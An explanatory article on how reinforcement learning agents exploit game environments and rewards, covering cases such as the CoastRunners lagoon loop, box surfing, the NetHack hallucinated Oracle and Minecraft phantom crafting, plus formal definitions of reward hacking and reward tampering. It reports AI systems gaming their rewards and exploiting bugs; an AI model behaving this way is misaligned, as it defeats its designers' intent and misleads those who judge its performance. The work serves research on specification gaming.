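# How reinforcement learning agents exploit multiplayer and networked games

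## What counts as exploiting a game environment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour over many attempts to increase that number. Researchers often use games because they take little computing power to simulate, can run faster than real time and come with a score or a winner. Agents trained in this way have beaten leading professionals at Go and at the video game Dota 2. They have also earned high scores in ways the games' designers did not intend, because an agent learns only from the game as the program runs it, which never exactly matches the game its designers imagined.

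### The reinforcement learning loop

Hobbyists and researchers train agents to play Rocket League, an online game in which cars play football with an oversized ball. They usually build these agents with RLGym, a software toolkit that turns the game into a training environment. Matches range from one against one to four against four, and the team with more goals after five minutes wins, according to *Lucy-SKG* (2023), a paper by Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues on training an agent for the game.

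The agent first receives an observation, which lists where the ball and the cars are, how fast they are moving and how much boost fuel each car has. It then chooses an action, which is one combination of the car's controls. In the set-up that RLGym's *Training an Agent* recommends, the game holds that action for eight ticks of its physics clock, and the agent then gets a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. This cycle is one timestep. An episode runs from a kickoff to a goal, but the software ends it early if nobody touches the ball for 30 seconds or if the episode reaches 300 seconds. Every 100,000 timesteps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely and other actions less likely.

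The agent uses a policy, here a neural network, to choose its next action from what it observes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines a policy more formally as a mapping from the history of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. The agent's objective is to maximise either its average reward or a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. The game's manual and the customs of fair play affect the policy only if they change an observation or a reward.

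The environment is everything, apart from the policy itself, that determines the agent's observations and rewards. It includes the physics, the scoring code, the other players, and the software layer that connects the agent to the game (the wrapper).

### Self-play and shaped reward

An agent for a competitive game needs opponents, and human ones are slow and few, so developers usually use self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from thousands of expert games and then played different versions of itself. Nexto, a well-known Rocket League bot, played roughly 250,000 hours against itself, according to *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League*, a news item on DeepLearning.AI's site. Nexto's developers ran many accelerated games at once, because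 that much play would otherwise take 29 years. In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the environment keeps changing during training.

Goals are also rare, and self-play does not solve this. An untrained car bumps about the pitch and may never score. If it does, the goal gives little information about which earlier actions helped. Designers therefore add shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate steps, to make a hard task learnable. RLGym's guide gives 10 points for a goal. At each timestep, it also gives up to 0.1 for a ball moving towards the opponent's goal, up to 0.01 for driving towards the ball, and 0.002 for being in the air, so a goal is worth as much as 5,000 timesteps in the air.

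Each extra reward term is a guess about what good play looks like, and the guess can be wrong. Necto, Nexto's predecessor, received a reward for accelerating the ball on contact, in any direction. Moschopoulos and colleagues noticed this and replaced the reward with one that penalises hits towards the car's own goal.

There is a known way to add such rewards safely. Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed it in 1999, and Moschopoulos and colleagues build on it. The designer picks a function Φ that rates how promising each state *s* of the game is, and pays the agent only for changes in that rating:

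F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below one that multiplies a reward for each timestep of delay. Over an episode of T timesteps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), so the route between those states makes no difference. A car gains reward by approaching the ball, loses it by driving away, and gains nothing by repeating the manoeuvre. RLGym's reward for driving towards the ball lacks this property because it rewards approaching without penalising retreat. A car could in principle collect it repeatedly by shuttling back and forth, although the size of the reward for a goal and the 30-second cut-off make that a poor strategy. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article on unintended solutions, shaping rewards without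 the cancelling form can change which policy is best.

### The intended game and the implemented game

The intended game is the game as its designers meant it to be played, including rules they left unwritten because any sensible player would know them. The implemented game is the game as the program runs it, with its bugs and omissions. Human players fill much of the gap with common sense and physical intuition, but an agent has only the implemented game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, describes the agent as bound only by what the programmers enforced. Many rules are missing because designers overlooked them. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a designer's false assumptions are often details that never occurred to anyone.

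The game an agent trains on may consist of several programs. An agent trained with RLGym's guide plays RocketSim, a faster simulation of Rocket League, through a wrapper that adds its own rules, such as the cut-off after 30 seconds without a touch of the ball. Both the simulation and the wrapper can make the implemented game differ from the intended one.

Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues call it specification gaming and define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It takes two main forms. A score exploit stays within the intended rules but uses a flaw in what earns reward. An environment exploit uses a flaw in the game's physics, rules code, interface or network. For example, agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek rode on boxes to get past walls.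 This box surfing was an environment exploit because the program let an agent push itself along without touching the ground.

The most extreme kind of environment exploit is what Leike and colleagues call reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. They point out that Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. They concede that existing examples of reward tampering are somewhat contrived.

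### The CoastRunners boat race

The standard example of a score exploit comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported it in a 2016 OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI was training agents on games through its Universe software and had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect how well a player raced.

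The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. It scored on average about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Clark and Amodei add that completing the course normally could not have produced so high a score.

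The agent could keep scoring in the lagoon because the targets reappeared. If each one had stayed down after a hit, the agent could have hit only three targets there and would have had to move on. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a reward function cannot be judged by itself, because points for collecting items along a path seem like a sensible incentive to follow the path, but not if the items respawn.

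Later retellings have changed some details. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's account they were the game's own score. Dharna and colleagues place the game among the Atari titles of an older benchmark, though OpenAI ran it through Universe. The original post is also limited evidence, because it does not say how many training runs ended in the lagoon or how OpenAI measured the human average. It does show that an agent trained on the game's ordinary score learned to circle instead of race, and the explanation is simple enough that nobody has had much reason to doubt it.

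### Why the line is blurred

OpenAI could have stopped the circling by rewarding progress around the course, which changes the reward, or by stopping the targets from reappearing, which changes the program. The same flaw can therefore be seen as a fault in either the reward or the environment. Dharna and colleagues accept this and call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since reward and environment together specify the task.

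In practice, researchers sometimes classify an exploit by how it was fixed. In the strategy game StarCraft II, some agents let enemy shields recover so that they could earn reward for damaging them again, which is clearly a score exploit. Another StarCraft II case is harder to classify. Agents left the area in which the wrapper let them give orders, and the game's built-in AI took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues class this as an exploit of the environment because the researchers changed the boundary code, and say it would have been a score exploit if the fix had been a penalty in the reward.

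Exploits are better classified by what the agent relied on than by how the flaw was repaired, because the choice of repair may depend on which file was easier to edit. The rules of CoastRunners allow any player to hit targets in a lagoon, so the fault lay in how points were awarded. The battle that the StarCraft II researchers had set up did not include handing one's army to another program, so the fault lay in the software, regardless of what they did about it afterwards. Some cases will still fall between these two categories. The distinction makes no difference to the learning algorithm, since either flaw reaches it only as a higher reward.

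### Three things that are not exploits

A surprising strategy may be entirely legal. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its famous move 37, which commentators at first took for a mistake. David Silver of the AlphaGo team, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, explains that Go players learn to make this kind of move, a shoulder hit, on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move. It broke a convention about how to play well, but no written or unwritten rule, and it helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Go also leaves little room for exploits, since it has few rules and a program can enforce all of them.

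An agent may also win because its opponent has a specific weakness. The Rocket League bot Nexto handles the ball better than almost any human but is poor at kickoffs. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* reports that an RLGym developer known as Aech told players that several such bots had learned good kickoffs early in training, then lost the skill as the rest of their game improved. A player who beats Nexto from the kickoff has found a flaw in Nexto's policy, while Rocket League itself is working as intended. This distinction is easy to lose in multiplayer training because the opponent is part of the learner's environment, and the learner can gain reward from the opponent's mistakes just as it could from a physics bug.

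The headline of that article refers to cheating by people. RLGym's developers meant their bots for offline play, but somebody built separate tools that put Nexto into ranked online matches, and players used it to climb the rankings. The human breaks the rules by letting a machine play in a contest meant for people, while the bot just plays car football well. PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace* reports that Psyonix, the game's developer, banned accounts that had run bots. Psyonix later announced additional bot detection along with Easy Anti-Cheat, a program that detects cheating software on players' computers. Gamewave's *Rocket League va accueillir son anti-cheat dans quelques jours* (2026) gave 28 April 2026 as the starting date and quoted players who expected the bots to get around it. These measures are consistent with this reading because they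 target players and don't change the game's rules or physics.

### A test for hard cases

In most disputed cases, a behaviour counts as an exploit if the designers would repair the program, including the code that computes the reward, after seeing it. The designers of the hide-and-seek game would want to stop box surfing, and OpenAI would want a different reward for CoastRunners. Nobody would change the rules of Go because of move 37. Nexto's kickoffs are a reason to train Nexto further, and its use in ranked matches is a reason to ban the people running it, but neither is a reason to repair the game.

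The test depends on the designers' intentions, so it cannot be applied by looking at behaviour alone. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and unwanted loopholes on a single spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. The answer can also depend on which designers one asks. The studio behind CoastRunners had sold a game that worked well enough for people who wanted to race, and the lagoon became a problem only when researchers used the score as a training signal. Krakovna and colleagues also note that someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score may regard a loophole as a good solution. Designers sometimes leave a known flaw in place because fixing it would cost too much, so the test has to be about what they would want to change, even if they never change it.

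### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how agents come to exploit games varies in strength. Mathematical arguments show what a reward maximiser would do under stated assumptions, but real training may never produce one. Analysing game and network software can identify openings without showing that any agent has used them. Controlled training experiments provide the strongest evidence, because researchers can repeat the training and observe what happens when they close a loophole.

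Much of the best-known material is anecdotal. Of the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved and the rest come from publications, interviews and other public descriptions. Such accounts can be reliable about what happened, but people pass on the stories that surprised them, so a collection of them does not show how often exploits occur. Reports from commercial and online games are more realistic, but outsiders can rarely inspect how the agents were trained.

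Other researchers deliberately look for weaknesses. Some train a policy only to beat one fixed opponent, which gives clear win rates but usually reveals weaknesses in the opponent rather than the game. Others plant a flaw in an environment so that software can count how often an agent uses it. These counts are exact, but they cover only flaws that somebody chose. Bug-hunting agents find real faults in real games, often because their designers rewarded them for doing so. Several famous examples involve evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate programs, or language models that never trained in the game. These examples show that some search or model could find a flaw, which is weaker than showing that an agent learned to use it from reward in that game.

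## Why reward maximisation finds flaws, and what competition adds

A learning algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether the reward came from good play or from a bug. Telling the two apart requires a description of the game that separates its rules from the behaviour of the other players.

### A formal definition of an exploit

Researchers who train several agents together usually describe the environment as a Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the players' actions, not on how the game got there. A Markov game has these parts:

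- the players, numbered 1 to n
- a set of states, each a complete description of the game at one moment
- a set of actions for each player
- a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the players together take the actions a
- a reward function Rᵢ for each player i
- a discount factor γ

The game also needs a rule for choosing the starting state. With a single player, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. A player's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and Jᵢ is player i's expected return. Jᵢ depends on every player's policy, because the other players' actions affect the next state and the rewards.

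Let G be the intended game, with transitions T and rewards R, and let Ĝ be the implemented game, with transitions T̂ and rewards R̂. A policy πᵢ is an exploit against the opponents' policies π₋ᵢ if

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; Ĝ) > Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; G)

In words, the policy earns more against the same opponents in the game as programmed than it would in the game as intended, so its return depends on transitions or rewards that the intended game lacks. In box surfing, the flaw is in the programmed transitions T̂, which let a seeker slide across the floor while standing on a box. In CoastRunners, the flaw is in the programmed rewards R̂. If each target gave its reward only once, a boat that raced normally would earn about as much as before, but the return of the boat that circles to hit the same targets repeatedly would fall sharply.

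Nobody can write down G in full, but researchers can apply the definition to one flaw at a time. They fix the flaw, rerun the same policies without further training, and measure how far the return drops. The fix has to leave the return from ordinary play roughly unchanged, or the returns before and after it will not be comparable.

The definition also shows why a learner cannot tell a bug from a weak opponent. If player 2's policy stays fixed, player 1 in effect faces a one-player game with the transition function

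T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T̂(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over player 2's possible actions a₂. Player 1 sees only samples from T₁, in which the opponent's habits and the program's bugs are already mixed together. Under the definition, however, beating Nexto at kickoffs is no exploit, because the same opponent would lose those kickoffs in a flawless version of Rocket League.

### Hackable rewards

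The best-known mathematical result on reward hacking concerns flawed rewards only. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, on which the agent trains. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

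Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their main result is that unhackable pairs hardly exist. If the agent may use any policy, including one that chooses actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take it. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in that space. The possible policies fill a solid region, so unless the two directions coincide, a small step from a point inside the region can raise one return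 while lowering the other, which makes the pair hackable.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. That guarantee fails once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days is truly worth 1.5 but scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic is truly worth 1 and scores 1. Agents normally randomise during training, because that is how they explore. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies close to the best possible does not restore the guarantee.

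This result establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists, without showing whether training would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and some later work uses a looser one. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

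Neither definition covers bugs in the game's dynamics, since both compare two rewards within a single environment. If the proxy and the true reward both measure only whether hiders are found, a hide-and-seek seeker that surfs to a shelter and finds them does well on both. A designer could make the theorem apply by keeping the faulty physics and changing the true reward to penalise surfing, but would have to know about the bug already.

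### How training finds rare flaws

Suppose random play triggers a flaw with probability p in each episode. The chance of at least one trigger in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the chance is above 99.99 percent in ten million training episodes, but only about 1 percent in ten thousand human test matches at the same rate. A studio could therefore test a game thoroughly by ordinary standards and never see a flaw that a training run is almost certain to hit. This comparison understates the testers' chances a little, because they don't play at random and may deliberately test walls and corners.

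Triggering a flaw once is not enough to make it a habit, because the algorithm reinforces all the actions in a well-rewarded episode, and most of them had nothing to do with the flaw. But if each trigger makes the next even slightly more likely, the expected wait between triggers gets shorter. If each trigger doubled the probability, for example, the expected wait would be a million episodes for the first trigger, 500,000 for the second and 250,000 for the third, and the flaw would be routine after about two million episodes in total. Real training is noisier, and a single lucky episode may have no lasting effect. It also matters how much experience the algorithm averages over before each update, as it did in the hide-and-seek experiment.

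Random search quickly becomes impractical when a flaw requires a precise sequence of actions. If the agent has ten actions to choose from and must make nine exact choices in a row, the odds are one in a billion per attempt. Ten million episodes with one attempt each would give a chance of about 1 percent. Real games can offer far more actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft with a simulated keyboard and mouse. At each step, the agent chose among 8,641 combinations of key presses, before counting the direction of any mouse movement. If it chose uniformly at random, the odds of hitting two particular combinations in a row would be about one in 75 million.

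Long sequences can be easier to find if the agent can start them from almost anywhere. A single episode may then contain a thousand attempts, which raises the odds from one in a billion to about one in a million per episode. Reward along the way helps even more. An agent that received a small reward for each correct choice, and kept that choice from then on, would need about ten tries per step and ninety in all. Designers use shaped reward to make the skills they want easier to learn in this way, but it also makes any flaw along the rewarded path easier to find.

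Training also changes which states the agent visits. A half-trained policy no longer plays at random, so it rarely visits states it has learned to avoid and spends most of its time in states that skilled play leads to. The agent becomes more likely to find flaws in or near those states, but it may have practically no chance of reaching a flaw in a useless part of the map.

### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

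A case from NetHack, a single-player dungeon game from 1987, supports the idea that agents that explore better find more flaws. In one research task, an agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The only reward is 50 for reaching her, so an agent that has to find her by chance gets almost no signal to learn from.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to supply a second reward. They showed Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens," and prompted it to choose between them. They then trained a separate network to turn those preferences into a number. A reinforcement learning agent, not the language model, played the game and trained on the sum of this number and the task's own reward. The extra reward for a message shrank each time it reappeared within an episode, which encouraged the agent to seek varied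 events.

The agent completed the task far more often than earlier methods that used no human demonstrations. Dharna and colleagues give its success rate as 40 percent, and the 2023 version of the Motif paper gives about 30 percent. But the agent hardly ever left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking, at the risk of being attacked itself, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software declared the task complete because it checked only whether a character that appeared to be the Oracle was nearby.

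Hallucination is a legitimate part of NetHack, so this counts here as a score exploit, and the fault lies in how the task recognised success. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find it. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found it either, and that the researchers suspected their extra reward had exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect misalignment by composition, because two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produced unwanted behaviour when added together.

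However, this is a single task, and other results from the same paper complicate the lesson. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. When they changed the task so that success while hallucinating did not count, agents trained with the method still made progress but succeeded less often. Better exploration let the agent reach both the loophole and the intended solution, and a small change in the extra reward determined which one it learned.

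### What a zero-sum opponent changes

NetHack has no opposing learner. An opposing learner changes how much a flaw is worth and how long it lasts. The simplest case is a symmetric zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and swapping the players changes nothing. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1. If an agent plays an exact copy of itself, both copies have the same expected return because the game is symmetric, and the two returns add up to zero because the game is zero-sum. Each copy's expected return is therefore zero, however well the agent plays.

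In a single-player game with a maximum score of 100, an agent that already earns 95 by ordinary play can gain at most 5 from a flaw. In symmetric self-play, the possible gain does not shrink as the agent improves, because its opponent improves equally and its average return stays at zero. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a flaw that always wins raises the return from 0 to +1 at any level of skill. Ordinary ways to gain an advantage also become scarcer as the opponent learns to block them, so unusual ones make up a larger share of those left to find.

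The opponent may respond by exploiting the same flaw. In the simplest form of self-play this happens at once, because both sides run the same network. Each side then tries to trigger the flaw first, and the average return goes back to zero. A player that stopped using the flaw would lose to one that kept using it, so training can settle into this state while the average return looks normal. In a single-player game, an abnormally high score might make a researcher suspicious, but in a competitive game someone has to watch the matches or test the agent against fixed opponents.

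Alternatively, the opponent may learn a counter. The flaw then loses its value and may disappear from play, although an agent can use it again if later opponents forget the defence. The possible responses depend on the flaw and on the players' roles. In hide-and-seek, for example, the two sides have different roles, so a hider may have no use for a seeker's trick and can only try to block it. The argument about zero returns does not apply directly to such games, since one side may have an advantage from the start.

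Competition can also remove some exploits. If a boat in CoastRunners earned reward only for finishing ahead of a copy of itself, circling in the lagoon would earn it nothing. Rewarding only wins prevents most score exploits, provided the program identifies the winner correctly. Agents can still exploit flaws in the physics or network code to get wins that the scoring code counts as valid.

### When both sides can gain

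Shaped reward often breaks the zero-sum condition. Suppose a fighting game gives a player +1 for each hit dealt and −0.5 for each hit taken. When two players hit each other once, both gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If winning gives only 10 and ends the episode, a player who could win now gets more reward, ignoring discounting, by continuing to exchange hits whenever more than twenty exchanges remain. Two agents could learn, without communicating, to stand still and hit each other until time runs out, while both their returns rise.

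Whether players would keep trading blows depends on what else they can do. If a player must stop attacking in order to dodge, trading blows is stable, because dodging means giving up hits that earn reward. If a player can dodge and attack at the same time, each does better by avoiding the other's blows, which raises its own gain per exchange from 0.5 to 1. Once both do this, neither lands a hit and both earn nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would gain from cooperating but each gains more by defecting, whatever the other does. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which independently trained agents kept defecting. Agents that considered how their actions would affect the other's learning learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other side defects. Ordinary learners may therefore fail to find or sustain mutual gain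 even when the reward allows it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes earlier work in which an agent playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. This resembles the fighting example, but the agent's reward came from a trained model of what people preferred, so the fault may have been in that model. The case does not show two learners profiting from each other. Shared incentives did cause trouble in the training method PAIRED, where the agent that set the conditions of play came to favour another agent.

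Designers can fix this flaw by making the penalty for taking a hit equal to the reward for dealing one. More generally, in a two-player game they can subtract each player's reward from the other's. In the fighting game, each side would then get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for an exchange of blows and could gain only by hitting more often than the opponent. The two sides could no longer both gain, but the shaped reward could still distort play, because a player might pile up hits when it should be winning the match.

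### Whether stronger agents exploit more

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a more capable agent is more likely to come up with surprising unintended behaviour, but that it may also behave more as intended because it is better at avoiding bad outcomes.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents on these proxies and measured how the true reward changed as they made the networks larger, by factors of roughly a hundred to ten thousand. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell suddenly, which they call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, while the true aim was to keep journeys short. Small networks learned to merge cars from a side road smoothly. Larger ones stopped those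 cars altogether so that the more numerous cars on the main road could drive faster.

Riverraid, the only game among the four, supports the claim less. In one version, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the true reward rose too. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they stayed safe without firing. Pan and colleagues do not report that larger networks used this bug more often. In another version, which penalised jerky movement too little, both rewards rose at first, but longer training lowered the true one.

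The study is good evidence that greater capability can make a harmless mistake in a reward harmful. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, since the researchers wrote the faulty rewards themselves. It also includes no competitive games. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that stronger optimisation makes language models exploit imperfect rewards more.

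The main objection is that a stronger agent may drop a shortcut that earns less reward in the long run. A possible example comes from Minecraft, where the VPT researchers first trained a network to imitate people in online videos and then improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items on the way to advanced tools. As Dharna and colleagues describe, a player can click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid fills. The item then appears in the inventory, although the player has not made it and cannot use it. The reward code counted this item as a real one.

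When the researchers started reinforcement learning from the general imitation network, the agent learned to collect rewards for phantom items. Without a working crafting table, it could not make a wooden pickaxe or anything that came after it. The problem did not appear when they started from a version trained further on the first minutes of human play, in which people reliably build crafting tables and simple tools. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which analyses an agent from this project after more than 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning, reports that the agent got an iron pickaxe in about 80 percent of episodes, far more often than it could have by relying on phantom tools.

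Whether a real item is worth more to the agent than a phantom one depends partly on the discount factor. Suppose a phantom item gives a reward of 1 immediately, a real one leads to a reward of 10 after 1,000 timesteps, and the agent has time for only one of them. With a discount factor of 0.999, the later reward is worth about 3.7 now, so the real item is better. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth less than 0.001, so the phantom item is better. The agent also has to reach the later reward often enough to learn that it exists, which is probably where the two starting networks differed.

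Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent which has mastered real crafting would abandon phantom crafting if it encountered the glitch again. This is plausible, but they report no experiment in which a competent agent encountered the glitch and stopped using it. The comparison between the two starting points is also weak, because *Video PreTraining (VPT)* states that its training results come from single runs.

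An agent's reason to exploit a flaw depends on how much reward the flaw earns compared with the best intended play. Phantom crafting was a dead end, so an agent that looked further ahead had a reason to avoid it. Staying in the CoastRunners lagoon earned more reward than finishing the race, so a better optimiser would have had more reason to stay there. In a symmetric game that rewards only wins, exploiting a flaw that always wins gives the highest possible return, so however good an agent becomes at ordinary play, it has a reason to give up the exploit only once an opponent learns to stop it.

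## Technical conditions in game software and networks

An agent can find a flaw in a game's software only if it can reach the flaw with its available actions and the code that computes the reward registers the result. Whether it then keeps using the flaw depends on the reward the flaw earns. The requirements for finding a flaw differ between parts of a game program.

### Physics and map boundaries

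A game computes motion in small steps, often dozens per second, and nothing in between. Suppose a ball travels at 60 metres per second in a game that runs 60 steps per second, so that it moves one metre per step. If a wall is half a metre thick and the program only checks whether the ball overlaps the wall at each step, the ball can be in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next. A very small ball would get through on about half of its attempts, depending on where the steps fell. Programmers can check the whole path between two positions, but this takes more computation, so they often do it only for objects they expect to move fast. An agent can benefit if it can make some other object move fast enough to pass through a wall, and if doing so increases its reward.

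The physics engine pushes overlapping objects apart, but it only approximates the forces when several objects press on one another. As a result, a steady push at an unusual angle can force an object through a wall. The hiders in the hide-and-seek game got rid of ramps this way.

Game engines store the shapes that players see separately from the shapes used for collisions, so a designer can forget to give a visible object a collision shape. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists walking through walls and hiding inside objects as typical results. The researchers compared a scripted test agent, which followed the game's navigation system, with a reinforcement learning agent. The learning agent found a shortcut that the scripted agent missed, because the scripted agent followed the designers' map of walkable areas and could only go where they expected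 players to go.

The edge of the map also needs code. An early version of the hide-and-seek game had no edge, and the hiders won by running away. Other games have a soft boundary, which lets players leave but penalizes them. Suppose a win gives +1, a loss gives −1, and each timestep outside the map subtracts 0.001. Two evenly matched agents each have an expected return of 0. If leaving the map guarantees a win, then, ignoring discounting, leaving gives a higher return as long as the agent spends fewer than 1,000 timesteps outside.

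### Actions and observations

Game designers rely on the limits of human hands and eyes without writing them down as rules. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) acknowledges that its agents react within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. It adds that Captain Falcon, the character they played, gains less from this than most, because many of his attacks take about 15 frames to become active. Fast reactions can still change a game. People cannot block an attack on sight if it lands 100 milliseconds after it starts, and designers can balance the game around that, but an agent that reacts in 33 milliseconds can block it.

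An agent can also send combinations of inputs that a gamepad makes impossible, such as left and right together. It benefits from them if the wrapper passes them on and the game gives them a useful effect. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* describes a Minecraft agent that had to choose between forward and back, and between left and right, because pressing both keys has no effect in that game. The restriction was meant to reduce the number of combinations, but in a game where opposite keys had an odd effect, it would also have stopped the agent from exploiting that effect.

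An agent's observations can include information that a human player would not have. A human player sees a picture, whereas many agents receive numbers taken straight from the game's memory. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for an online team sport that work this way, which keeps the policy small enough to run in real time. Nothing suggests that those agents received hidden information, but the method makes it easy to include some by mistake, such as the position of an opponent behind a wall. Training will use any input that helps to predict reward, and the resulting play may not look unusual, only like good intuition. Researchers can check for this by blanking out the suspicious number and rerunning the same policy. The VPT researchers avoided the problem by giving their agent only the screen image. Their software also reported game statistics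 and the contents of the inventory, but they used these only for tracking.

### Takeover scripts, crashes and illegal moves

Many games contain scripts that take control in special circumstances, for example when a player disconnects. The StarCraft II agents that left their permitted area triggered such a script. An agent benefits from this if the script plays better than the agent's current policy and the agent still receives the reward. If the script wins 60 percent of battles, a new policy that wins 5 percent gets more reward by handing over control, while one that wins 90 percent gets less. However, an agent that hands over control early in training gets no practice at fighting, so it may never reach 90 percent.

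Tournament software usually gives a player the loss if its program crashes, runs out of time or makes an illegal move, on the assumption that the program itself is at fault. An opponent can exploit this rule if its moves can cause the failure. In one five-in-a-row tournament, an evolved program won by crashing the others. An agent can learn to do this in training only if its opponents there can fail in the same way. A typical neural network does the same amount of computation for every move, so an agent in self-play is unlikely to exhaust its copy's memory. A program that reserves memory for every square between the pieces is easier to crash, because a distant move makes it reserve more.

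Discarding crashed matches does not remove the incentive to cause crashes. If a win gives +1, a loss −1 and a discarded match 0, an agent that is about to lose gains by crashing the match. If matches that run out of time count as draws, a losing agent has a similar incentive to stall.

Agents can learn to exploit time limits only if the clock runs during training as it does in the real match. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even Go has an overall time limit, so thinking for too long can do harm. If the training software pauses the game while an agent chooses a move, no agent runs out of time, and none can learn to put an opponent under time pressure.

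### Episode ends and score code

An agent that can end an episode will do so if continuing would give it a lower return. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward at each timestep to encourage quick wins, and gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An agent that needs 300 more timesteps to win would get 1 − 3 = −2, ignoring discounting, but would get −1 by losing immediately, so it learns to lose. If the designer instead rewards each timestep, the agent may prolong a match that it could win.

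In the VPT experiments, Minecraft episodes ran for ten minutes even if the agent died, so the agent could not use death to end an episode early. When it died, it dropped its items and reappeared near its starting point. It could therefore use death to return there without walking, but losing its items was a disadvantage in a task about collecting them.

Rules that end an episode can also prevent some behaviours from appearing. Simulations of a walking humanoid robot usually restart when its torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when a group of researchers removed this rule, the robot fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The restart rule had been excluding a whole class of movement, which a designer who relaxes such a rule for some other reason may not expect. The training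 method deliberately searched for varied gaits, so the case does not show that a reward for speed alone would produce this movement.

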